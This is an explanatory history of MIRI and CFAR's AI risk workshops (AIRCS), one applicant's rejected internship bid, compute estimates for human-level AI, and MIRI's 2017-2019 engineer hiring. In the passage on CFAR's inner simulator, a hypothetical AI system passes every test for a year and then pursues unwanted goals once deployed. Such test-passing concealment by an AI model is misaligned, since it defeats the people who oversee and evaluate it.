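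Salamon's case for the other half was that intelligent people, including good scientists, often have only a few stray intuitions about advanced AI and then stop thinking. Her example was the intuition that AI systems, being our offspring, would not harm us. Salamon (2020), in *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, explained that CFAR taught its techniques on everyday problems so that people could later use them on questions like those about advanced AI, where they have no expertise and no neighbours to copy.

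The inner simulator is CFAR's name for what a person expects to happen, rather than what they would say they believe. To consult it, a person imagines a specific event and notices how surprised they would be. Suppose a programmer says that a company would always notice if its AI system had learned the wrong goal. The programmer could imagine reading that a system had passed every test for a year and then started doing something nobody wanted once it was in use. If this would hardly surprise them, they do not really believe their original claim.

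Question substitution means unknowingly answering an easier question than the one asked. The concept comes from the psychology of judgement, particularly Kahneman's work. A person asked to estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in the next 50 years may instead judge how much the idea resembles a film. The remedy is to state both questions and check which one the answer fits.

A bucket error is a mistake in which a person treats several separate questions as one, so that an answer to one seems to settle the rest. Salamon's usual example was someone who stops believing in God and concludes that friends no longer matter, because both beliefs had rested on religion. She had also met people who did not want to consider whether AI was dangerous because, if it was, they might "have to" change jobs or move across the country. Once such people separate the question of whether AI is dangerous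 from the question of what they should do about it, they can examine the evidence without first committing to change their lives.

Adam Scholl, a CFAR staff member, described another confusion in *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), a public question-and-answer session. He met it extremely often at AIRCS and rarely at other workshops, in questions such as why having a goal is a reason to pursue it, or whether "x is good" means anything. Scholl would point at a nearby tree and say that asking whether it is strong makes no sense until one specifies whether "strong" means that it will not fall over or that its molecules hold together firmly. Similarly, a goal can be good by society's standards, by a person's current preferences, or by the preferences the person would have after more time to think. He considered teaching a class on this but expected some engineers to object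 that it was philosophy. The distinction matters for building a machine that does what people want, since the three standards could lead to different machines.

In Focusing, a technique developed by the philosopher and psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin, a person pays attention to a vague physical feeling about a problem, such as a tightness in the chest, and tries out descriptions until one seems to fit. A participant who felt uneasy about an argument for AI risk, but could not say why, might use it to find out whether the unease came from a weak step in the argument or from fear of the conclusion.

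### Double crux on an AI question

In double crux, two people who disagree each look for their own cruxes and together try to find one they share. They can then investigate that point instead of trading arguments that wouldn't change either person's mind.

Right after the double crux class, Milchior and staff discussed whether anyone would build an AI system with general, human-like ability. One staff member had followed machine learning closely and thought fewer than ten breakthroughs were needed. Another pointed to the speed of progress. Milchior also heard that if machine learning stalled, people would get there by simulating a brain. He agreed that progress was fast, but thought either route might need new fundamental science, which he did not expect anyone to pay for. In his view, companies would not fund ten years of research with no return, particularly if competitors could use the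 results, and universities had less money and needed their professors to publish quickly.

Milchior's crux was therefore whether anyone would fund long and uncertain research. This could well also have been a crux for the staff member who was counting breakthroughs, since breakthroughs need paid researchers. The two could then have looked at what companies were spending. Someone who thought that existing methods only needed faster computers would not have shared this crux, and Milchior would have had to look for another one with them. Milchior did not change his mind, but he learned that he was far more pessimistic about the future of research than most of the staff.

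He had chosen to practise the techniques on personal problems because he did not know how to begin on an AI problem. Others may have done the same. If so, part of the reasoning half worked as an ordinary CFAR workshop, and participants had to apply the habits to AI themselves. CFAR thought AIRCS seemed to help people reason better about alignment, but admitted that it had limited means of tracking its workshops' effects.

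### Circling

In circling, a group sits together and talks about what its members are feeling and noticing about one another at that moment. Milchior's workshop had a small circle on each of the first two days and a long one with everybody on the third. The staff told participants that no two circles were alike and that they would not really learn what circling was. Milchior, who wanted to know how to tell whether he was doing it correctly, found this "extremely strange and dubious". Another participant asked why they were spending time on it when they had only four days and had come to talk about AI.

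In the question session, Scholl said that many of the promising people around CFAR were bad at imagining what a conversation partner was feeling. He thought this was a problem for research too, because hunches about which direction to pursue often start as feelings that no one can yet put into words. Someone who can pick up a colleague's half-formed sense that an idea is promising can help develop it. CFAR had consulted specialists in this skill, as it might have consulted a philosopher about the word "good".

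The explanation is reasonable, but CFAR offered no evidence that circling made anyone a better researcher. Scholl also conceded that for a while CFAR had employed a few people who seemed to value circling for its own sake and sometimes discussed it in ways he found unhealthy. Ben Pace, who had benefited from circling himself, thought it fine for CFAR to explore practices that looked unpromising if it then produced explicit claims that other people could check. Without them, he could not tell from outside whether any of it was true.

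### Brains, evolution and supercomputers

Shlegeris gave a 70-minute talk on when human-level AI might arrive. As Milchior remembered it, he multiplied the number of neurons in a brain by how often they fire and, to cover all of evolution, by the number of living creatures. He compared the results with a figure based on the number, speed and memory of computers. He concluded that a supercomputer of the day should be able to simulate a human, and that a future one should be able to simulate the evolution of life. He then asked the audience what was wrong with this reasoning.

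The first comparison is easy to reproduce. A human brain has roughly 10^11 neurons, each with 1,000 to 10,000 connections to others. If each neuron fires about once a second, 10^14 to 10^15 signals cross those connections every second. In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy reviewed several ways of estimating how much computation would match the brain's abilities. He thought 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and considered figures from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible.

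The fastest supercomputer of 2019, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, performed about 1.5 × 10^17 operations a second on the standard test. That matches about 150 brains by Carlsmith's central estimate, or one and a half by his high one. A person of 30 has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so by the central estimate their brain has performed about 10^24 operations. Summit could have performed that many in about eleven weeks.

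The comparison with evolution gives a different result. Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, estimated in a 2020 draft that the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons had performed about 10^41 operations. Twenty million Summits would need a billion years to do that many. If supercomputers doubled in speed every two years, it would take more than a century before one could do it in a year. Either Milchior misremembered this part of the talk or the talk was much too optimistic.

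Evolution still matters to the argument because it produced human intelligence through a process that involved no understanding. If developers had as much computation as evolution used, they could in principle find intelligence by trial and error without understanding how it worked. This sets an upper limit on how hard the problem can be, although by Cotra's estimate the limit is very high. The brain estimate is much lower but gives no information about how to write the software.

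Milchior raised a narrower objection at the talk, that a simulation of evolution would need to include the creatures' surroundings and interactions as well as their brains. He kept his main objection to himself. When he taught beginners to program, they would ask why their programs did not work, and he would wonder why they had expected them to. He thought that things do not work by default, but only when somebody has a plan and makes a precise effort, so he saw no significance in the fact that no supercomputer had yet produced a mind. Most programs also fail at first, and hardly anyone could afford weeks of supercomputer time to find the mistakes.

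He was right that computing power alone does not produce a working program, as Carlsmith's condition about the right software also implies. But Shlegeris's argument required only that somebody have the hardware and a strong enough reason to make the effort, not that intelligence appear by accident. That again raises Milchior's doubt about who would pay. Developers were using more than 10^24 operations to train single models by 2022, and by late 2026 the best AI systems could often complete programming tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. The brain comparison has therefore held up well as a rough guide to when hardware would stop being the main obstacle, though getting there took years of expensive engineering.

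### Distress about AI risk

Salamon believed the subject itself could harm people. Over twelve years, she had talked with a few hundred people who were starting to take the Singularity seriously. The Singularity is a future in which AI more capable than humans rapidly transforms the world. She guessed that taking it seriously was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. Some people could no longer buy hot cocoa without wondering whether the money should go towards saving the world. Others sat on the beach with friends because rest was on their to-do list, but could not enjoy it. Some decided that honesty mattered less when the stakes were so high, or handed their career decisions to whoever happened to work at MIRI.

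She thought these people had dropped a sensible habit when they lost their justification for it, although there were other good reasons to keep it. Honesty, for example, matters even more when people are cooperating on something important. Kaj Sotala, who had been through many of these troubles himself, replied that this did not explain why some people suffered so much more than others. He had already felt worthless and guilty, and the new ideas gave him better arguments for those feelings. On his account, the same workshop could be harmless for one participant and dangerous for another, and the staff would have had little chance of telling in advance who was at risk.

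Salamon thought CFAR's own teaching was part of the trouble. People have habits that protect them from bad ideas, such as dismissing whatever sounds absurd, trusting a feeling of disgust, or doing things because their job requires it. These habits also get in the way of thinking about AI risk, so an instructor who wants to help may weaken them, which also makes the participant easier to persuade of false things. She guessed that the effect was significant but not overwhelming. This is a serious admission from one of the founders, because the workshops combined training that lowered people's defences with an alarming argument, made by people who were also recruiting.

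The staff dealt with distress in several ways. In one class Salamon asked participants to list reasons why thinking about AI risk might be a bad idea. They suggested that it could speed up the arrival of dangerous AI and that some people would panic and be unable to act. The staff also talked with people one to one, and Salamon thought that just meeting others who had been through the same thing helped a good deal. She also found it useful to explain why hobbies still matter and to discuss the unilateralist's curse. The curse is that when many people can each take a drastic step alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits is likely to take it, so anyone who feels sure they must act should check with others first.

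The staff sometimes held back. Milchior asked a MIRI researcher why there was no lecture on how soon dangerous AI might come. The researcher answered that they did not want to be the one to tell everyone why they were going to die in the next few decades. Milchior sympathised but thought the workshop was meant to address this.

He also reported that Salamon had given participants a rule not to talk about AI safety to anyone who had not asked to. They could mention the words or recommend a book with a warning, but should save the details until the other person was sure they wanted them. He compared this to not showing people pictures of slaughterhouses without their consent. Salamon replied that neither she nor AIRCS had asked anyone to follow such a rule. She said she usually followed a similar one herself, with exceptions, and told people so when they asked whether to spread the word about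 AI risk. She tried to answer whatever people were curious about while letting them take in a difficult subject at their own pace.

One way to do that was to return to a workshop after a few months. Salamon wrote in December 2019 that many people spent a workshop thinking hard about AI risk, went back to their ordinary job or studies while they digested it, and then came again. She also knew many people who had avoided the subject because they feared how it would affect them, and who felt able to think about it after learning CFAR's techniques. At least one of them later told her that this confidence had been a mistake.

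## One applicant's account

Arthur Milchior went to Bodega Bay because MIRI wanted to meet him before deciding whether to offer him an internship. He specialised in logic and automata theory, the study of simple abstract machines. He had worked as a postdoctoral researcher and wanted to earn a salary again. He told the story in *AIRCS Workshop: How I failed to be recruited at MIRI*. Shlegeris, Salamon and Ben Pace, who worked on LessWrong, replied in the comments, so most of the disputed points have two versions. MIRI linked to the post and the discussion in its newsletter early in 2020.

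### The application

Milchior had discovered MIRI through Yudkowsky's writing, starting with *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction in which Harry thinks like a scientist. (CFAR gave every AIRCS participant a printed copy.) MIRI's research looked like fun to him, but he had never found enough detail to imagine how he would start programming any of it.

In February 2019 Yudkowsky shared a Facebook post in which Shlegeris urged every software engineer in the effective altruism movement to apply if they could "imagine wanting to work at MIRI". Milchior did not really match this description, since he was only loosely connected with the movement and was a researcher who sometimes programmed. He applied anyway and left it to MIRI to decide whether he was suitable.

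The process began with an online quiz from Triplebyte, a company that tested programmers for employers. Milchior found it extremely easy. He then had two one-hour calls with Shlegeris. In the first, he said he was not convinced that MIRI's work mattered. He argued that MIRI raised money by persuading people that it did, so it had a reason to be persuasive whether or not its beliefs were true. The best argument he could see for the work was that the founders had thought it important at the beginning, when they could not have known that anyone would pay them for it. This is a good reason to think the founders were sincere, but weak evidence that they were right. Milchior had already told Shlegeris that Yudkowsky's conviction was not enough to convince him. He expected the application to end there, but Shlegeris did not seem to mind.

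The second call covered programming and theory, with a short exercise that Milchior completed. Some of his answers were wrong. One question concerned Coq, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. He answered from what he knew of Haskell and a related language, and a friend later told him that the Coq concept shared only its name with the one he knew. For another question, he described a suitable way to store some data and knew how its speed would change as the data grew, but could not prove it, though he realised afterwards that the proof was easy.

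Shlegeris then asked Milchior to do a two-day programming project and invited him to an AIRCS workshop. Milchior did not understand why MIRI would invite him to California before it knew whether he would pass the test. Shlegeris later explained that he had thought Milchior was very likely to do well on the project, and Milchior did do well.

The project took 14 hours, and MIRI paid for all of them. Milchior did not disclose the rate, but said that two hours' work paid more than a French PhD student earns in a day, so in two days he earned more than a week's PhD pay. Shlegeris said the rate was lower than a contractor in the Bay Area would charge, and that the work was unusually difficult. Milchior had never heard of an employer paying for a job interview. In France he had spent hundreds of euros travelling to interviews.

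The payment also affected how he judged MIRI. Once it seemed seriously interested in him, he read its critics, some of whom said that its work was unimportant or that it resembled a cult. He understood the comparison, since MIRI asked for money to save the world. But MIRI was paying him, at the best rate he had ever earned, and he found it hard to be frightened. He also reasoned that a salary and a 1% chance of doing important work were better than most jobs he could find. The payment was fair evidence that MIRI did not want his savings, but it didn't show whether the research was any good.

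### Candour in front of the recruiter

Milchior could practise CFAR's techniques on personal problems, and one of his biggest was that he needed a salary. Others, such as finding a town to live in, depended on it. The staff member helping him might later be asked for an opinion of him, and so could affect whether MIRI hired him. Practising on a question about AI would have avoided this, but that was easiest for people who already knew the field, and Shlegeris doubted that Milchior knew it well enough.

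Milchior had the same difficulty with circling. As he understood it, the staff were asking him to be as honest as possible about his feelings while MIRI considered him for an internship. Shlegeris called this "a pretty bad description of what circling is", but was sorry it had come across that way. On the last day the staff asked participants to fill in a feedback form, so Milchior had to review part of his job interview before he knew the result. By then he was fairly sure he would not get the internship, but not sure enough to feel comfortable.

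Milchior did not accuse anyone of spying on him. He believed that the staff sincerely wanted to meet and teach people, and that nobody was taking notes. When he first raised the problem, someone from MIRI told him to think of the workshop as a place to socialise and perhaps make contacts, not as a job interview. He answered in the post that an event can be a job interview even if the people running it do not think of it as one. He was right about this, because MIRI had told him that it wanted to meet him there before deciding.

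During the trip to the beach, Milchior found the courage to tell Shlegeris how hard it was to attend a CFAR workshop and a job interview at the same time. Shlegeris could see why circling might be a problem but thought there was nothing he could do about it. Milchior suggested warning applicants in advance, and added that his difficulties would disappear if he already had an answer. Since MIRI could not yet offer him the internship, this implied he would rather be refused immediately. He quickly said he was not asking for that. He admitted in the post that this was dishonest, because he did want to know but feared that asking would lower his chances.

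Shlegeris kept asking participants what they thought was wrong with his arguments, but Milchior held back again. He kept his main objection to the talk about supercomputers to himself, partly because it "probably would not have helped" his recruitment. This did MIRI some harm, because Shlegeris wanted to find out how people reasoned when they disagreed with him, and at least one applicant gave him a weaker objection than his main one.

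### What he hoped to learn

Milchior had arrived with four goals: to find out what people could do to make AI safer, to understand why some thought the risk was so high, to get the internship, and to enjoy California and the rationalist community. He rated the last mostly a success, the second "kind of a success", and the other two complete failures.

The classes did not tell him what work there was to do, so he asked the staff. One of them advised him to read online forums about alignment and write down any ideas he had. He really wanted to ask why MIRI was hiring developers, since he still had no idea what he would do in the job, but he decided that it would be in bad taste to remind people why he had come. MIRI's secrecy would have limited the answer, but Soares had already disclosed a good deal in his 2018 update, including that engineers would build software to test the researchers'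 ideas. Milchior had told Shlegeris that he had only skimmed MIRI's writing, so he was partly responsible for not knowing this, but Shlegeris could have explained some of it in a few minutes.

Edward Kmett, the Haskell developer, gave a partial answer in the comments. He looked for obstacles in the research surrounding MIRI's work and tried to remove them, and sometimes he helped with a private project close to his own experience. He also supplied software libraries and introductions. Some of what he wanted to do needed outside criticism and would not have worked in secret. His position was unusual because Soares had given him a lot of freedom to choose his work, which an intern could not have expected.

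Milchior wanted to know why the staff were so worried. He agreed that an AI system with the wrong goals would be extremely dangerous, and that a hundred researchers should spend their careers on the problem if there was even a 2% chance of all life being destroyed within a century. He asked the staff only to explain why they thought the chance was at least 2%.

That chance is the product of three others: that someone builds a general AI system within the century, that it has badly wrong goals, and that it then destroys all life. If the first and last are each one half, the total reaches 2% when the chance of badly wrong goals is only 8%. If the chance of building the system is instead 5%, the chance of wrong goals has to be 80%, and below 4% the total cannot reach 2%. So someone who gives the last part a one-half chance has to be very doubtful about one of the other two to stay under Milchior's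 2% bar.

His reported answers all concerned whether anyone would build such a system. Milchior had not followed machine learning, so he could not check the staff's impression of its progress. As a logician, he also objected that fast progress is no guarantee of reaching a goal that is infinitely far away, since a number can keep doubling without becoming infinite. The argument is valid, but evolution produced human brains, which are finite, so the distance to general intelligence is presumably finite too. His doubts about who would pay for the research were a better reason to expect a long wait. But to dismiss the risk because of them, he would have had to be almost certain that nobody would build such a system this century, and he did not say that he was.

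A MIRI staff member told him that his questions showed he did not really understand the risks, but one commenter thought he had understood the arguments rather well and paid unusual attention to detail.

### The refusal and the replies

Half a week after the workshop, Shlegeris wrote that after more discussion "we decided that we don't want to move forward with you right now". Milchior thought of several possible reasons. He had taken less part in the discussions than others, had said he was not convinced the risk was so high, and had found most of the talks too general to say anything concrete about. But MIRI had known most of this since the first call. The refusal did not surprise him, but he was puzzled that MIRI had considered him at all.

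Milchior briefly considered whether MIRI had already decided to reject him and had kept quiet so that he would still come. He dismissed the idea because Shlegeris would have had to lie consistently for the whole workshop. Shlegeris confirmed that the workshop had made the difference and thought this "totally reasonable". His best guess beforehand had been that Milchior knew too little about AI safety to suit MIRI immediately, but he had invited him because Milchior was very smart and a good programmer, and it would have been "really cool" if it had worked out. At the workshop, Shlegeris concluded that his guess had been right and "the gamble hadn't paid off". He told Milchior that he hoped they would keep in touch.

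The gamble made sense for MIRI. Bringing one more person to Bodega Bay probably cost a few thousand dollars plus staff time, and good programmers who would fit in were hard to find, so even a small chance of success could justify the expense. Milchior took the same gamble without knowing that the recruiter thought the odds were against him.

He made this point in his reply. He suspected an illusion of transparency, the tendency to overestimate how well others can tell what one is thinking. Shlegeris's guess about his background would have helped him, but he did not recall hearing it. At most companies he would have assumed that he needed experience in the field. But MIRI seemed unusual, and he thought it might want programmers who liked working with rationalists and could learn the rest. This was reasonable, since MIRI had told engineers in 2018 that they did not need to have done research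 before, and CFAR had told computer scientists in its *May Newsletter* of 2019 that they could attend AIRCS without any experience of AI risk. People could easily confuse the requirements for attending with those for getting a job.

Shlegeris said he mainly tried to be as upfront and accurate with applicants as he could. He thought he was unusually open with them, but said this often was not enough "to make everything okay". He believed he did warn applicants that the workshop might be awkward for them, and was somewhat surprised that the awkwardness had surprised Milchior. Milchior conceded that he might have forgotten the warning or not taken it seriously enough, though nobody claimed to have told him about the odds.

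Salamon pointed out that recruiting for MIRI was only one purpose of AIRCS. Some people went straight from a workshop to a job at MIRI, some took research jobs elsewhere, and some found that the field did not suit them. She considered all of these good outcomes. Milchior was surprised that she felt the need to say this, because he had written much the same. His difficulty arose because the workshop had several purposes, so her description does not resolve it.

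They therefore agreed on most of the important facts. Milchior did well on the test. MIRI had not decided before the workshop and based its decision on what happened there. Shlegeris and Salamon also agreed that the arrangement was awkward. They disagreed with Milchior about how openly MIRI had dealt with him and what circling required of people. Milchior accepted that he had misremembered some things that others said. He left the text of the post unchanged, with a link to Shlegeris's reply at the top, because he wanted to record how the workshop had felt to him. When the speaker who had tried to simulate a worm's nervous system corrected him too, Milchior wrote that he was starting to be frightened by how much he had got wrong.

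### Teaching and selecting at one event

Many teachers also select people, as when universities examine their students or employers watch interns learn. Teaching and selection conflict little when people learn by doing something that also shows them at their best, such as writing good Haskell in front of a recruiter. But a CFAR class works best when people bring a real difficulty to it, and applicants have a reason to hide their difficulties from an employer. Even an instructor who promises that nobody is taking notes can't promise to forget what a participant said, and if they have to give an opinion a few days later, they may not know what it is based on.

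Pace defended the general approach. He thought it best to look for interesting people with unusual ways of thinking and to put off judging them for as long as possible. He also thought both sides would learn more from several days of conversation than from a two-hour interview or a coding project. This is a good argument for letting recruiters and applicants spend time together, but it does not explain why that time should include circling or exercises on personal problems. Applicants could have skipped those and still talked to the staff at meals and in the classes on AI.

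The warning Milchior proposed would have taken little effort, and it would have been more useful in writing, since he and Shlegeris disagreed about whether he had already received one. MIRI described the workshops on its public page as a place to discuss AI risk and learn some thinking tools, and did not mention hiring. Adding a sentence there would have let every applicant know what to expect, but it would not have changed their reasons for hiding things.

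An early decision would have removed the conflict, but MIRI had invited Milchior because it was undecided, and Shlegeris needed to consult his colleagues. Milchior imagined that MIRI might also worry about refused applicants damaging the house, but Shlegeris said this had not been a concern. A better compromise would have been for Shlegeris to say before the flight that he thought an offer was unlikely, and why. Some applicants would have stayed at home, and MIRI might have lost a few good ones. Those who came would have known what they needed to show, and would have had a realistic idea of what was at stake when deciding how much to reveal.

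MIRI could also have kept the two roles apart by having CFAR instructors with no say in hiring lead the personal exercises, while MIRI's recruiters stayed out of the room. This would have been difficult in a house where everyone ate together and some staff both taught and recruited, but it would have addressed Milchior's complaint most directly. Salamon expected slower progress. She wrote that the staff kept getting comments and making small adjustments, and that job applications were perhaps always a bit awkward.

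### How typical he was

Pace thought the prospect of a job had affected Milchior somewhat more than it affected the median person at such events, and that most people there had a strongly positive experience and could ignore it. Pace had often felt the same tension at social gatherings of rationalists and effective altruists, where a conversation might influence someone's career, and did not know what to do about it. But the median participant is the wrong comparison, since many people at AIRCS had not applied for anything. Milchior mentioned that others at his workshop hoped to work at MIRI. Their reactions would be better evidence, but none of them seems to have published an account.

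The commenter who thought Milchior had understood the arguments also said that he himself had left a workshop similarly confused. He attended the 2016 event for machine-learning students, which MIRI did not help to run, so his experience can support the complaint about unclear teaching but not the one about hiring. *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here’s what happened next* cites Milchior's story among several negative impressions of MIRI, and warns that people with bad experiences may be more likely to write about them.

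MIRI's rejection may have coloured Milchior's memories, as he acknowledged. He tried to write as much as he could before the answer came, but he wrote slowly and MIRI replied quickly. Still, he said that most of what he wrote about the workshop was already in the feedback form he had filled in on the last day, before he knew the result. If so, his main criticisms were not just a reaction to being turned down for the internship. He also said he was glad he had gone and hoped the post would come across as positive overall. He had written it for future applicants, as the account he would have liked to read before applying, and was disappointed that the first commenters all worked for MIRI, CFAR or LessWrong.

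## The target of ten hires and what came of it

In December 2017, MIRI (2017) announced that it wanted "around ten new research staff over the next two years, mostly software engineers", which would roughly double its research team. Until then it had planned to grow slowly to between 13 and 17 researchers and stop there. Its fundraiser brought in $2.5 million, twice the highest of its three targets. MIRI had said that reaching the highest target would let it hire about twice as fast as planned, so a lack of money would not limit its hiring.

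### Counting the hires

MIRI's research staff included mathematicians as well as engineers. Only people who joined after the announcement counted towards the ten, which excluded the five 2017 hires listed in MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018). Sam Eisenstat, Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen worked on agent foundations, and Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton were the first engineers. Liptrap had a doctorate in mathematics and had spent four years at Google. Tarleton had been lead architect at a search start-up and had attended the first summer fellows programme. MIRI had little experience of recruiting engineers, and it got help from Blake Borgeson, a computational biologist who had co-founded the drug company Recursion Pharmaceuticals and later joined MIRI's board.

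In September 2018 MIRI introduced two more research staff, Shlegeris and Ben Weinstein-Raun. Weinstein-Raun had worked on self-driving cars at Cruise Automation for two years. Shlegeris had been recruiting for MIRI since late 2017, which is probably why MIRI later left him out of its count. In late November, MIRI (2018) told donors that it was up two research staff and that ten was still "a doable (though ambitious) goal". It thought around ten workshop participants had good prospects of joining full-time in 2019.

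Edward Kmett and James Payor joined within weeks. Payor had studied mathematics and computer science at MIT and spent three years at a software start-up. According to MIRI's *December 2018 Newsletter* (2018), he had also won a silver medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition for school students. In its review of 2018, published in May 2019, MIRI counted three hires since the announcement: Weinstein-Raun, Payor and Kmett. It now thought it would most likely reach six to eight by the end of 2019, though nine or ten still seemed "quite possible".

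MIRI (2019) reported in December that it had made eight of the ten hires, with a ninth person due to start in February 2020. The monthly newsletter lists five new research staff for 2019 and a sixth due in February, which matches that total once the three hires from 2018 are added. MIRI named three of the five. Jeremy Schlatter was a software engineer who had worked at Google and on OpenAI's program for playing the video game Dota 2. Rafe Kennedy had studied physics and philosophy at Oxford and worked at a data science start-up. Evan Hubinger had designed Coconut, a functional programming language, and co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper on the danger that training produces a system with goals of its own. Seraphina Nix, who was finishing a mathematics degree, was due to start in February.

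MIRI counted 20 people on the research team, including Nix and someone on a six-month trial. Subtracting the nine leaves eleven at the end of 2017, which fits MIRI's statement that the team had doubled in two years. Either few people left in that time or MIRI had already subtracted those who did. Departures matter here because in 2017 more researchers left than MIRI had expected, so the team grew by less than it had budgeted for.

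MIRI had made eight of the ten hires by the deadline and nine of them two months later, a respectable result for a target it had called ambitious. The result looks worse beside a prediction Shlegeris made in November 2018. He wrote that MIRI would hire dozens of engineers if it could, but that hiring was hard and the number would more likely be about ten over the next year. A year later someone pointed out that only Kmett and Payor seemed to have joined. Shlegeris replied that there had been about five, some not yet announced, and that he had been "off by a factor of two".

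The two results are compatible. Shlegeris had predicted ten engineers in one year, while MIRI's target was ten research staff of any kind in two years. By MIRI's count, seven research staff joined between Shlegeris's prediction and the end of 2019, so about two of them were probably not engineers in his sense. Hubinger, who came with his own research agenda, is most likely to be one of those two. Counting Weinstein-Raun, who joined earlier in 2018, about six of the eight hires were engineers, which fits the description "mostly software engineers".

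### Why there were fewer engineers than Shlegeris predicted

MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), published in November, asked for engineers with "high-end Google programmer levels of capability" but said they did not need "a 1-in-a-million test score or a halo of destiny". That standard was high, but thousands of people probably met it. MIRI also told readers not to assume that a nonprofit could not pay them enough, because salaries were flexible. The most exciting projects required living in Berkeley, and Soares warned that the work would be "a pretty terrible deal" for anyone who only wanted a job.

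By November 2019 Shlegeris thought MIRI had to be pickier about technical ability than he had believed when he started recruiting, because small differences in skill led to relatively large differences in how much an engineer got done. He gave three reasons. The work involved a lot of abstract computer science, where programmers vary more in productivity. MIRI's code relied on what he called "crazy abstractions", many of them from Haskell, which made good programmers faster and more accurate but slowed down those who had trouble learning them. And because management was flat, engineers often had to decide what to work on and how, so they needed to understand the whole project and where their part fitted.

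Dependent types, which Shlegeris advised applicants to learn, show what he meant about abstractions. An ordinary type can specify that something is a list of numbers. A dependent type can also include a value, so "a list of exactly five numbers" is a type of its own. A function that joins two lists can then have a type stating that a list of length *m* and a list of length *n* give a list of length *m* + *n*. If the programmer drops an item, the type checker rejects the function before anyone runs it. The programmer sometimes has to prove facts to the checker that seem obvious, such as that *m* + *n* equals *n* + *m*. People who enjoy this work end up with far fewer mistakes in their programs, but those who don't can spend an afternoon on a simple list function.

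Shlegeris had also come to put more weight on whether a person would do well in MIRI's self-directed environment. Each requirement was reasonable, but together they greatly reduced the pool. If, for example, half of all high-end programmers could work comfortably with these abstractions, half of those worked well without much direction, and half of the remainder shared enough of MIRI's outlook, only one in eight would be left. Some of those might not want to move to Berkeley to work on research they could not read about beforehand. The real proportions are unknown, but a programmer who read only the line about Google would have overestimated their chances.

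This also weakens Soares's argument that excellent engineers from many backgrounds could speed up the research. Shlegeris thought that with more management capacity, MIRI might be able to hire engineers who were great in many ways but lacked some of the specific strengths it needed. In an ordinary software company, a manager splits a project into parts and gives each engineer one, with a description of what it should do. MIRI had few people who could do that, and it was proud of its lack of bureaucracy. Each new engineer therefore had to be a junior researcher to some extent, and MIRI had always found researchers hard to recruit.

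His remaining explanation was that hiring took time, because MIRI wanted to know people fairly well before offering them a permanent job. He had also become more convinced that it should start them on an internship or a trial. The number of hires in any year therefore depended partly on candidates MIRI had met long before. This explanation is more hopeful than the others, because delayed hires would still arrive, whereas a higher bar would keep numbers down permanently. Nix's arrival and the person on trial fit this explanation. But only about half as many people joined in 2019 as MIRI had listed as good prospects a year earlier, which suggests that selectiveness mattered too.

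Shlegeris asked readers not to let this put them off. He thought many people who would suit MIRI did not realise it, and he pointed out that MIRI sometimes hired people who knew no Haskell. He suggested that it might be worth taking a job as a Haskell programmer to become a stronger candidate, but felt "slightly awkward" about recommending a plan aimed at a single employer. He was right to be uneasy, because MIRI's senior staff gave up on the main software project about a year later, and anyone who had changed jobs on his advice would have been preparing for work that was about to end.

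### Internships and retraining grants

Internships gave MIRI a longer look at candidates than a workshop could. It hosted nine research interns in 2018, for an average of about two and a half months. Six came for ten weeks in the summer and mostly worked on mathematical questions, especially the tiling agents problem. Three more came later in the year. MIRI listed about $170,000 for the interns, which is nearly $19,000 each, or about $7,500 a month. The full cost was higher if that figure covers only the extra spending. MIRI said it had raised the pay to attract interns with an engineering focus, who had good offers elsewhere.

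By May 2019 MIRI wanted to hire three of the nine and had made formal offers to two, hoping that at least one would join by the end of the year. Hubinger, who had worked on *Risks from Learned Optimization* as a MIRI intern, joined that year. Trying people out for a few months was a cheap way for MIRI to avoid a bad hire, but an engineer with a permanent job would have had to quit or take a long leave, with no guarantee of further work.

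The AI Safety Retraining Program was meant for people in that position. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 for it, to provide stipends and guidance to programmers and other technical people who were thinking of moving into work on AI risk. Each would study full-time for three to six months. Shlegeris chose the recipients. MIRI took no formal applications, but anyone interested could write to him.

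It made two awards in 2018, totalling $54,000. At that rate the whole grant would have paid for five or six people. One recipient, Carroll Wainwright, became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with academics and campaigners. This met Open Philanthropy's aim for the programme, which was to move people into the field, but it did not bring MIRI any closer to ten hires.

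MIRI recruited mathematicians separately and, by its own account, much more slowly. It generally hired agent foundations researchers whom it already knew from online discussion, visits or the summer programme. Applications to the summer programme more than tripled, from 50 for 20 places in 2017 to over 170 for 30 places in 2018. Meanwhile, engineers, whom MIRI had expected to be easier to hire, were joining at half the rate Shlegeris had predicted.

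### Edward Kmett and the functional programmers

Kmett was the best-known person MIRI hired in these years. He maintained many of the libraries (collections of reusable code) that other Haskell programmers relied on, and had popularised a tool called the lens.

Since Haskell functions do not change stored data, a program that corrects the house number in a customer's record has to build a new address and then a new record that contains it. This becomes tedious when the data has many layers. A lens combines two operations on one part of a larger structure, one that reads the part and one that returns a copy of the whole with the part replaced. A well-behaved lens obeys three laws. Reading a part straight after replacing it gives the new value. Replacing a part with its current value changes nothing. Replacing a part twice has the same effect as making only the second replacement.

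Lenses are useful because they combine. Joining a lens from the customer to the address with a lens from the address to the house number gives a lens from the customer to the house number, which obeys the laws if both pieces do. A programmer can therefore build tools for complicated data out of small parts and be confident that they work. The trade-off, which Shlegeris described, is that beginners often find the types in Kmett's library very hard to read.

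MIRI (2018) announced Kmett's arrival on 28 November, six days after the research update. Jaan Tallinn paid for the first part of his employment. Kmett was to spend some of his time helping MIRI recruit and the rest on his own project, a programming language meant to make it easier to write complex programs with guaranteed properties. MIRI stated that this project was independent of its new research directions and not part of its core focus. One of the eight hires was therefore mainly working on something other than the research MIRI had wanted to expand.

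His value to the expansion was his reputation. MIRI used the announcement as a job advertisement, telling functional programmers that their mix of theory and practical engineering suited its research particularly well and that it could hire many of them. An unknown institute that would not describe its work would otherwise have struggled to get their attention. People who used Kmett's libraries every day had some reason to think MIRI was technically serious because he had chosen it, but they could learn little about the private research from his choice, since he mostly worked on other things.

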